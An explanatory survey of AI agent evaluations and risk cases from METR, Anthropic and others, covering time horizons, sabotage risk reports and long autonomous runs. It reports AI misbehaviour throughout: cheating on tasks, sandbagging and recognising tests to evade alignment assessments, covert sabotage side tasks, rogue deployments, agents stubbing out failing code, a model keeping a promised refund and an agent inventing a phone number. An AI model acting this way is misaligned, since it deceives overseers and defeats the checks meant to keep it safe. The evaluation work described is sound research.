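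For step 4, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two methods. An AI monitor read GPT-5's reasoning and found little sign that the model was strategically underperforming, though it caught many cases of cheating. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the company knew anything that would make the results misleading.

METR later pointed out a weakness in step 5. METR had defined the successors covered by its claim by how much more capable they were, so the claim was close to a statement that future models will lack dangerous abilities as long as they are not much more capable. In its next report, METR defined the successors by a period of time instead.

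### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: extending the claim by six months

METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This was 18 percent above GPT-5's horizon and in line with the trend. To account for models that OpenAI had not yet released, METR estimated how high the horizon could be in April 2026 if the trend continued.

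METR projected Codex-Max's horizon forward using the same kind of resampling that produces its confidence intervals. For each resampled data set, it estimated Codex-Max's horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, then extended the horizon at that rate. It started the projection 60 days before the release, because OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model in internal use. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5 percent of the resamples exceeded. For April 2026 this worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought most other ways of extrapolating would stay below 20 hours, and it adopted 20 hours as its upper bound, partly because of confidential information from OpenAI.

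An agent with a 20-hour horizon would fail at least half the time at larger projects, such as rebuilding a Flash video game from playing it. If its 80 percent horizon were four times shorter, as METR expected, it would also fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. METR had tried two projects that it estimated at over 20 hours: a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game written to a specification. Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each, three of the five by an early version, and GPT-5 had done no better. Five straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45 percent on that task, so the results are consistent with METR's claim but don't show that agents were far from succeeding.

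The forecast assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power. METR acknowledged that it had been making such projections for only about eight months. By February 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's enlarged suite. A leading model had therefore come close to the April worst case two months early, although this is not a direct test of the forecast because the model came from another company and the tasks were different.

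### Checking that the score was not too low

If Codex-Max's true horizon had been several times the measured one, the extrapolation would have started from too low a value. METR therefore recalculated the horizon under several other assumptions.

| Change to the measurement | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out seven tasks that seemed to be broken | 3 h 28 min |
| Count cheating as success | about 3 h 50 min |
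| Make both changes | about 5 h 15 min |
| Use OpenAI's own Codex harness | under 1 h |

The figure for the Codex harness is a rough estimate from a somewhat different set of tasks. METR gave the model a budget of 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest METR had used up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. An AI monitor screened 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. METR's staff confirmed cheating in 14 of those and scored them as failures.

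METR considered even the 5-hour figure far from concerning, but its conclusion was less secure from that starting point. Fivefold growth from 5 hours 15 minutes gives about 26 hours, so two scoring choices were enough to put the projection above the 20 hours that METR was willing to call safe. METR had good reasons not to start from the 5-hour figure, because a run that cheats has not done the task and METR had looked for broken tasks only among the failures.

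Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to rule out than a poor harness. To sandbag only in tests, a model must be able to tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. METR expected Codex-Max to recognise its tasks fairly easily. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, using an AI monitor for some and reading the rest by hand. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. In an earlier trial, the same kind of monitor had caught 79 percent of artificial examples of sandbagging.

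Only 31 of these transcripts came from METR's capability tasks, all from RE-Bench, so the check did not cover the HCAST tasks that make up most of the suite. METR called its evidence weak and relied more on the score's agreement with other benchmarks and with OpenAI's own expectations. A model that was holding back would have had to do so consistently, on tests run by different people, and still score near the trend.

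OpenAI also assured METR that it had not suppressed relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR accepted these statements without verifying them. The schedule was also tight. On November 12 METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing. It collected its main results again and shared a preliminary report two days later. OpenAI had the right to approve the publication. METR changed no conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and tokens.

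### How much a failed test is worth

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance, before any testing, of being over a capability threshold. A model over the threshold would fail a certain test 20 percent of the time, and a model below it would fail 90 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be over the threshold and 20 of those would fail, while 810 of the other 900 would fail. If the model fails, the probability that it is over the threshold therefore falls from 10 percent to 20 in 830, or 2.4 percent.

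Now suppose the testers' elicitation is poor, so that a model over the threshold fails 60 percent of the time. There are then 60 capable models among 870 failures, and the probability falls only to 6.9 percent. The testers see the same failed run in both cases. How much that run should lower the probability depends on how likely a capable model was to fail, which the testers can't learn from the run itself.

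How much a second test helps depends on why a capable model might fail. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the harness lacks something that a capable model needs to succeed and a weaker model couldn't use. With an adequate harness, a capable model fails 20 percent of the time, as before, so its overall failure rate is 60 percent. If both tests use the same harness, it will be inadequate for both or for neither. Of the 100 capable models, 50 then fail both tests because of the harness, and 2 of the other 50 fail both by chance. Of the 900 weaker models, 729 fail both. So 52 of the 781 models that fail both tests are capable, or 6.7 percent.

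| | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Good elicitation in both tests | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Poor elicitation, with separate causes | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| Poor elicitation, with one shared cause | 6.9% | 6.7% |

If the tests share a flaw, a second failure adds almost no evidence, because the first failure already made the flaw more likely. Better tasks would not solve the problem. Even if every weaker model failed and every capable one passed whenever the harness was adequate, the 50 capable models with an inadequate harness would still fail every test. They would be 50 of the 950 models that failed, so the probability that a failing model is capable could never drop below 5.3 percent.

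If checking the harness reduced the chance that it is inadequate from 50 to 10 percent, a single failed test would bring the probability down to 3.3 percent. METR's trials with other harnesses and its reading of the model's reasoning can therefore be more informative than another batch of failed tasks.

The same arithmetic applies to sandbagging. A model that deliberately fails tests will fail every one it recognises, however different the tasks are. Real evaluations seldom come with numbers like these, and Anthropic's staff could not agree on a precise probability in the sabotage report discussed next. But whether several pieces of evidence share a flaw is central to the disputes over those reports.

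### Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR's two threats involve a model that does a great deal of work alone. A model could also do harm by misusing the access it has in its ordinary work at an AI company or in a government. In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report, separate from the system card, about sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It covers actions, such as tampering with safety research or planting backdoors in code, that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible.

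The case makes three main claims. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than "tens of minutes of autonomous action". On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when asked to. And it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across interactions.

The first claim rests on Opus 4's lack of ability. The model made mistakes in two- and three-digit arithmetic, called functions that did not exist, and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. The second claim draws on the first, because a model this unreliable would fail at complicated sabotage often enough for someone to notice. The third relies on alignment tests, in which researchers put the model in simulated situations and look for harmful behaviour. Those tests are informative only if the model is not faking good behaviour, and one of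 Anthropic's main reasons for thinking so is that Opus 4 is bad at sustained deception. Its limits in long, complex work therefore support the case both directly and by making the alignment tests believable.

Anthropic acknowledged that the support is uneven. Limited reliability is more reassuring about harms that need many steps, such as running an unauthorised copy of the model for weeks, than about one-off actions. Of the nine pathways to harm it examined, Anthropic was least able to rule out leaks of its own secrets, though it also thought these were the furthest removed from a catastrophe.

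METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's overall conclusion but found that Anthropic had not explained how complex some of the harmful actions would have to be. Sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data might take only a few steps if a company took no precautions, so a model that fails at hour-long tasks could still do either.

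METR also accepted the first claim, with reservations. It thought a very expensive harness, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 samples, might make Opus 4 reliable at many hour-long software tasks. Such a harness would be impractical for a saboteur, and METR considered hour-long tasks far below what sabotage would need. It recommended that Anthropic find ways to establish upper limits on task length for models that can do tasks of tens or hundreds of hours, since a limit of tens of minutes would soon be out of date.

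Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic had promised such a report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that complying with its policy would not depend on rule-out claims, which were becoming harder to make. The report now described the model as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a specialist hours. Two of the four claims in the new case still depend on what the model cannot do.

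| Model | Claim | Main support | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Unreliable at long, complex tasks | Observed errors and test results | Agree |
| Opus 4 | Cannot reliably hide what it does on complex tasks | Unreliability, sabotage tests | Mostly agree |
| Opus 4 | Unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals | Alignment tests | Mostly agree |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce such goals | Earlier models, training incentives | Mostly agree |
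| Opus 4.6 | The alignment assessment found no evidence of them | Alignment tests, monitoring of use | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 | Very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment | Unreliability, sabotage tests | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 | Limits in hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards | Limits in long, complex work | Agree |

The third claim about Opus 4.6 is the main link between the others. The assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals, but this shows that the model has none only if it could not have hidden them. Anthropic pointed to small failures in ordinary work, such as mistakes with dates, ignored tools and accidentally deleted files. It argued that a model that makes such errors would be unlikely to keep up a deception across a very large number of tests and monitored interactions.

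Anthropic's sabotage tests added little to this argument. In SHADE-Arena, where the model must complete a harmful side task while appearing to do only its main job, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18 percent of attempts when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic said this was not strong evidence because it had no human results for comparison and had not fine-tuned the model for the task. A second test measured whether a model can misbehave rarely enough that spot checks miss it. Anthropic had no confidence in the results because it had elicited Opus 4.6's capabilities poorly.

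METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and objected to much of the reasoning. It found very limited evidence for any upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The main evidence was a small staff survey, which METR did not trust to catch worrying new abilities, and there were few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. METR still accepted the fourth claim, which relies on those limits together with Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic also told METR privately that the SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This slightly reduced METR's concern about that result but made it slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

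### When the model can recognise the test

Evaluation awareness threatens alignment tests more than tests of ability. Anthropic pointed out that a model inclined to sabotage has a clear reason to hide it, whereas a model that is good at virology or AI research has less reason to hide its skill. Anthropic said the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments was the possibility that a model would recognise when it was being tested and behave differently.

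Anthropic ran most of its important tests of Opus 4.6 both with and without an intervention on the model's internal activity that was meant to suppress the belief that it was being tested. To make the tests more realistic, it also used the instructions and tools of its real coding product, modelled some scenarios on high-stakes work inside the company, and filtered out unrealistic steps. Opus 4.6 talked about being tested roughly as much as Opus 4.5 had, and this had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on its willingness to help with misuse. Anthropic concluded that it had the problem under control for now.

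METR was less sure. Anthropic argues that deception is a long, complex task, at which an unreliable model would slip up. METR had already objected in its pilot review that a model may recognise a test without deliberate reasoning. Training rewards good results and penalises the cheating that developers catch, so a model might learn to behave well whenever a situation resembles a test, just as drivers slow down when they see a police car. This habit would leave no trace in the model's written reasoning, and even a model that fails at hour-long projects could have it.

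Anthropic could reply that a model with only a tendency to behave well in tests would still need to reason at length to carry out a complicated sabotage campaign, and that this reasoning would probably be visible. This is a good defence of the overall conclusion, but it supports the claim about complex harm more than it supports the alignment tests. If the model recognises most of the scenarios as tests, even many good results would share the flaw in the worked example, and another fifty scenarios of the same kind would add little evidence.

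Similar problems affect the claim that a model would not sandbag, or pretend to be less capable than it is. Anthropic argued that it had trained Opus 4 hard for reliability, which makes sandbagging difficult, and that a model with bad intentions would gain from seeming competent because people would then give it more access. METR countered that if the training used mostly short tasks, the model could still hold back on long ones. It also thought that a model could conceal its abilities strategically, for example to mislead researchers about the trend while it waited for a better opportunity.

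METR doubted the alignment tests for Opus 4 but still considered the risk low, mostly because the model's abilities were very limited. That argument was weaker for Opus 4.6, which could do tasks of several hours and for which METR saw no convincing upper limit. The remaining support came from Anthropic's expectations about its training, its safeguards, and the limits described in the fourth claim. METR also questioned how far Opus 4.5's good record applied to Opus 4.6, because it considered the changes in scale and training significant.

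METR (2026) wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence for a reviewer writing in March, but a developer does not have it when deciding whether to release a model. It is also weak evidence that a model is not waiting for a better opportunity. Anthropic discussed that possibility in its February report and thought a model was very unlikely to become so cautious without some warning from earlier, clumsier models.

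### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. METR could no longer base its risk argument on agents' general failure at long tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify, such as finding vulnerabilities, optimising code and reimplementing existing programs. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents recreated some complex programs that would take people weeks, without seeing the source code.

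The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary's actions. METR based this on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (including one to hack METR's own infrastructure) and information from the companies about how they used the agents. Agents facing hard tasks also routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Some apparently successful runs on long tasks turned out to be cheating, so a count of completed projects overstates what the agents could do.

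The central question was whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but that they could not hide one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

This inability argument is narrower than the one about GPT-5, and METR's conclusion about robustness also depends on how the companies would respond. It does not contradict the November report, which was about agents that sustain themselves in the outside world, a harder task than starting an unauthorised job on a company's own computers. But an agent's time horizon would no longer be enough to show whether the new argument holds. An agent that can rebuild a large program in what would be weeks of human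 work gets constant feedback from tests, while one hiding from investigators may learn that it has made a mistake only when they find it.

Much of the assurance therefore depends on abilities that METR's software tasks were not built to measure. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It now favours assessing whole companies repeatedly over assessing single models at their public release, which is too late for a threat that begins with internal use.

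## September 2025 to July 2026: runs that last hours or days

While METR was measuring the difficulty of tasks that agents could finish, developers began to publicise how long their agents kept working. A long run can reveal things that a suite of scored tasks can't. Each task in a suite starts from a clean state, so mistakes don't carry over, whereas a bad decision in the first hour of a run that lasts for days stays in the code or the plan until the agent notices it. The agent also produces far more text than fits in its context window, the amount a model can take into account at once, so the harness has to replace older material with summaries, and instructions can get lost. If such a run ends in a good result without human help, the agent must have kept going, recovered from its errors and stuck to its goal.

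Some problems also develop too slowly for a short test to catch. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI argue that passing a bounded test shows only that a model solved the task once, not that it would keep doing so for weeks as its memory fills up and small biases compound. They ran five simulated communities of AI agents for 15 days, with the same roles and starting conditions but different models. The communities had visibly diverged within the first week, and the outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the loss of a whole population. Because the study ran only one community per model, plus one that mixed models, it can't separate the effect of the model from luck.

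Published accounts of a run usually leave out how many other runs failed, how much people helped and how good the product was. The failures matter because developers choose which runs to publicise. If a developer tries ten projects that each have a 10 percent chance of working, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one works, and the public will probably hear only about any that worked.

### Thirty hours with Claude Sonnet 4.5

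When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had seen the model stay focused for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks. The Verge reported that in one of these runs the model built a chat application similar to Slack, in about 11,000 lines of code. The announcement did not include the number of attempts, logs, or an outside assessment of the code.

METR put Sonnet 4.5's 50 percent time horizon at just under two hours. This is compatible with the 30-hour figure, which measures clock time rather than human working time and comes from a run that Anthropic selected. A chat application also breaks down into many small pieces, most of which the model could do easily. The claim is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 could, at least once, work for more than a day without getting stuck, a clear advance on the early agents that kept repeating a failed action. It is poor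 evidence about how hard a problem the model could solve, and no evidence about how often such runs succeed.

### The Bun port

A much better documented case is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust in May 2026. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

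He began with a three-hour conversation with Claude about how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, which Claude turned into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he ran the agents on all 1,448. They worked in about 50 workflows. Each workflow was a loop in which one copy of Claude wrote code, at least two others looked for bugs in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change and had instructions to assume it was wrong. At the peak, 64 copies were working at once.

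The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the Rust code took about two days and that none of it worked at that point. Most of the 11 days went into repairs. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, got the program to start, and then worked through the failing tests. Within two days of the first full test run, they had cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23. This is strong evidence that the agents could recover from errors on a large scale.

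The 11-day project is much weaker evidence of autonomy. For most of that time, Sumner was reading the agents' output and changing the workflows when something went wrong. Two minutes into the main translation, the agents began to interfere with each other's work by running version-control commands in a shared folder. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He fixed both problems by changing the instructions. Nobody knows whether the agents would have noticed the problems by themselves, and a program full of placeholders would still have compiled. No single agent had to remember the goal for 11 days, because each had a small job and the workflows and Sumner kept the project on course.

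The quality of the result is less open to doubt than in most demonstrations. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests apply to both the Zig and Rust versions, and they make more than a million checks. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. By July, users and developers had found 19 bugs that the old version did not have, and the team had fixed them all. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) independently checked this by searching the installed program and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

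The Bun case is also unusual because the agents had a complete working original to copy and could use the million checks at any time to test whether they had copied it correctly. Few projects of this size have such an exact specification or a supervisor who wrote the first version himself. The case supports the claim that one expert with many agents can do a year of well-specified engineering in under two weeks. This claim is about uplift (how much faster people work with a model), and the case does not show that the agents could have replaced the expert.

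### Scored tests that take days

A scored test can provide information that a demonstration leaves out, because the testers fix the rules in advance and report failures too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports one such test, Vending-Bench 2, in which the model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks. Its score is its final bank balance. Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017.59, compared with $5,478.16 for the previous best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

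The year is simulated, so it measures neither the length of the run nor human working time. The test is long because the model has to make thousands of decisions that depend on one another. An agent that forgets to restock, or stops checking its suppliers' prices, keeps losing money until it notices. The score therefore supports a claim that Opus 4.6 pursues a goal more consistently than earlier models, but not that it runs a business well. Andon Labs, which built the test, estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly eight times Opus 4.6's result. The company also found that Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money, which raised its score.

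The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of its ten runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Finishing all 32 steps requires high reliability at each one. If every step had the same chance of success and the first failure ended the run, a model would have to succeed at about 96 percent of steps to finish three runs in ten (0.96^32 ≈ 0.27). At 90 percent, it would finish about three in a hundred. Real agents can retry a step, so the 96 percent would include steps completed after a failed attempt. A modest improvement in recovery can therefore let a model that never finished a run sometimes finish one,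 and a developer who sees only unfinished runs may have a model that is closer to finishing than those runs suggest.

The model completed the attack in three of ten runs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 65 percent for its completion rate. Three successes are enough to refute a claim that the model can't carry out a long attack by itself on a network of this kind. But the network had no active defenders, so the runs don't show that the model could do the same against a company that was monitoring its network.

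### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the June launch of MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding benchmark mentioned in METR's May report. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, developed it with METR. An agent receives documentation, some example tests and a working program that it can run but not inspect. It then has to write a new program that behaves identically. The 25 target programs range from small utilities to programming language interpreters.

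To pass, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of the tests are hidden from the agent while it works, so it can't store the right answers in a table. According to Epoch AI, agents have no internet access, and scoring takes place in a separate environment without the original program, so the new program can't secretly call it. The testers also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

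The best-known result in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* concerns gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines that biologists use to work with evolutionary trees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, but nobody timed a person doing it. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on an obscure command for editing dates, so the task remained unsolved under the benchmark's rule.

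Another agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, in a run that cost $2,600. Epoch AI did not report that run's result in its announcement. The 14-hour run is much better evidence because readers know what it produced. Epoch AI's public leaderboard now stops each attempt after seven days.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper's overall tally, which reflects the best results across several models and many attempts. For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one run was perfect, and for four more the best run passed over 99 percent of the tests. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives each model's solve rate, which was 56 percent for Opus 4.7, 44 percent for GPT-5.5 and 32 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large programs, but the paper, as Clark quotes it, counts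 Apple's configuration language pkl, at 61,000 lines, among the programs that Opus 4.7 rebuilt successfully. The two accounts may be applying different standards, since the gotree result shows that a program can be nearly perfect and still fail.

The targets are open-source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed to rebuild others they seemed to remember. It concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, though it can't rule out some effect.

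Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks these results show that AI systems can explore an unfamiliar environment and learn to reproduce what they find there. That may be so, but MirrorCode gives the agent exceptional help by letting it get the correct output for any input from the original program, as often as it likes. The results support METR's narrower claim from May about long projects whose progress is easy to verify. Unlike the Bun evidence, they come from runs with no supervisor.

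### An app in the App Store

Most valuable work has no original to compare it with, so people have to judge it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for studying a few long, messy tasks in real settings, with experts reading the logs closely. They allow people to step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, provided that they record every intervention. For the first task in their project, CRUX, they asked Opus 4.6, running in the open-source harness OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the bureaucracy, such as certificates, forms and a privacy policy, than in the programming.

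The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, completed the paperwork and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. The agent spent nearly all of the run waiting, so saying that it worked for ten days would be misleading, even if literally true. Checking on the review accounted for about $975 of the roughly $1,000 cost.

Partway through the wait, the agent began handing the checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes without being told to, and its running cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour. It also lost track of where it had stored its login details and needed human help. Of the five human interventions, Kapoor and colleagues count only this one against the agent, and they attribute the others to Apple's rules and a crash of the harness. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form, a failure that nobody noticed until they checked the logs.

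The app was mediocre. Its sound switch does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors. Apple accepted it anyway, so approval was a weak test of quality. Apple's reviewers also raised no substantive objections, so the run did not show how the agent would handle a rejection.

One success in one full attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a study like theirs can't rank models or show how reliable an agent is, and they offer it as an early warning of what may soon become common. One case is enough for that purpose. Now that an agent has managed one automated submission, Apple has reason to prepare for a wave of them, whatever the success rate, because a spammer can try again after a failure.

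### Research questions that agents could not answer

The project's next study is about AI research, and of all the cases it comes closest to the claim that a model cannot replace researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so that the agent could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was trained on. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw one question at a time, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented graphics chips. The papers' authors then graded what it wrote.

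The authors rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify and the writing almost impossible to understand. For the second paper, the agent tried a few ways of building a detector. When those failed, it concluded that no method could work, which one author called "a huge leap".

The agents handled the engineering very well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but they did none of the research. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their coauthors. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The median estimate of the probability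 that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30 percent.

The logs show that the research went wrong after the agents had chosen their first ideas, which the authors found reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Both agents tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets, dropped them quickly and never started over. The first agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The second discarded six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days elaborating a negative result. Both used less than half of their budgets for model use.

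The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and over about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, including that the data was hand-picked. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An agent working on MirrorCode can learn from a failed test what to fix, but an agent whose reviewer finds the whole design unconvincing has to work out what to do instead. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the engineering and the research. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call the missing ability creativity, judgement or something else.

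Two failures are weak evidence of inability, but some of the usual objections carry less weight here. The team tested whether a better harness would help by repeating the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. That agent found a more realistic data set but again ran experiments too small to settle the question and made no new contribution. It also mismanaged its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the earlier agents had left most of theirs unused. More time might have helped too, since the original research took months, but with so much budget left, the earlier agents were not obviously short of time.

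The study also gave no human researcher the same six days, so it can't show that a person would have done better. Most human submissions to NeurIPS are rejected too, though few experts would give many of them a 1. The graders are coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Several leading members of the team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, which they disclose. They have published the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public. The team could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

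The study therefore supports the claim that, in mid-2026, two leading models in general-purpose harnesses could do the engineering for a research project but handled the open-ended part badly. The failures were similar across models and questions, which makes this more convincing than three failed runs alone would be. Extending it to all AI research, or to models released since, would be a guess. The finding fits Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 is not close to substituting for its senior researchers, but Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested that model. They also don't know how much of AI progress depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving well-defined measures, which agents already do well, agents could speed up AI development considerably without being able to write a publishable paper.

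## November 2025 to May 2026: research tests are passed and staff surveys replace them

The agents in the NeurIPS study were good at engineering but bad at deciding what to investigate. Anthropic's own research tests mostly measure engineering, because in most of them the model's task is to improve a number. This limitation hardly mattered while Claude models scored below the pass marks, since a model that can't do a researcher's engineering can't replace the researcher. But Claude Opus 4.5 passed most of the tests in November 2025, and so did Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic then needed other grounds for placing them below its threshold, which was then the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

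### What the tests ask

Anthropic used two suites. The first has six tasks. In the kernel task, the model has to make a small program run faster. In the forecasting task, it has to predict a time series as accurately as an expert's program does. In another, it has to write a harness that helps a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 3, do well at a text-based task. The remaining three tasks are to speed up the code that trains a small language model, to train a four-legged walker within a limited budget, and to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language from a specification and some test cases.

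Experts wrote reference solutions for most of these tasks, and Anthropic estimated how many hours of expert work a given score represents. On the kernel task, a 4-fold speed-up counts as one hour, a 200-fold speed-up as eight hours and a 300-fold speed-up as forty.

The second suite consists of self-contained research tasks, some from training material in alignment research and some scaled down from past projects by Anthropic's researchers. The score is a weighted average over the tasks. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the suite's designer set the pass mark of 0.6 by judgement, reasoning that a model that couldn't do most of these tasks would not meet expectations as a new researcher.

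Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, fell short of most of the thresholds. In the model's card, Anthropic reported a best kernel speed-up of 73-fold, but the hardest version required 100-fold. Opus 4 scored 0.625 on the harness task, which required 0.9, and sped up the training code threefold on average, short of the fourfold threshold. One run of the walker task just passed. On the second suite, Opus 4 did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 0.44. In line with these results, all the researchers Anthropic surveyed agreed that Opus 4 could not do an entry-level researcher's work.

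The results for the next two models were very different.

| Test | Pass mark | Expert time it represents | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | 100-fold speed-up | Between 1 and 8 hours | 252 | 427 |
| Forecasting, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | No estimate | 5.71 (fail) | 5.86 (fail) |
| Harness for a weaker model | 0.9 | 8 hours | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Language-model training | 4-fold speed-up | 4 to 8 hours | 16.5 | 34 |
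| Four-legged walker | 12 | 4 hours | 19.5 | 22.0 |
| Compiler, complex cases | 90% | 40 hours | 69% (fail) | 66% (fail) |
| Second suite | 0.6 | No estimate | 0.604 | 0.612 |

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had crossed the thresholds on most tasks and named forecasting as the only exception, but by its own figures the model also fell short on the complex compiler cases. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.5 on both. Anthropic called the first suite saturated or close to it and announced that it would discontinue the tests, but it was still reporting results from them in July.

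Both models also failed a test that Anthropic used for a lower threshold, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Passing required fixing more than half of 45 real bugs, each rated at over an hour of work. Opus 4.5 fixed 21 and Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24. Anthropic had already put the safeguards for that threshold in place, so it did not treat the failures as reassuring. A model can fail this test and still pass a kernel test at a level rated at a full working week, so the hours a task takes a person are evidently a rough guide to whether a model can do it.

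The result also depended heavily on the harness. Opus 4.6 achieved its 427-fold speed-up with an experimental harness, but its best result with Anthropic's standard harness was 190-fold, below the best run of Opus 4.5. On Anthropic's scale, the standard-harness result corresponds to just under eight hours of expert work, and the experimental one to more than forty. Anthropic concluded that its existing tools might be limiting the model's performance.

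### Why a pass can't rule anything out

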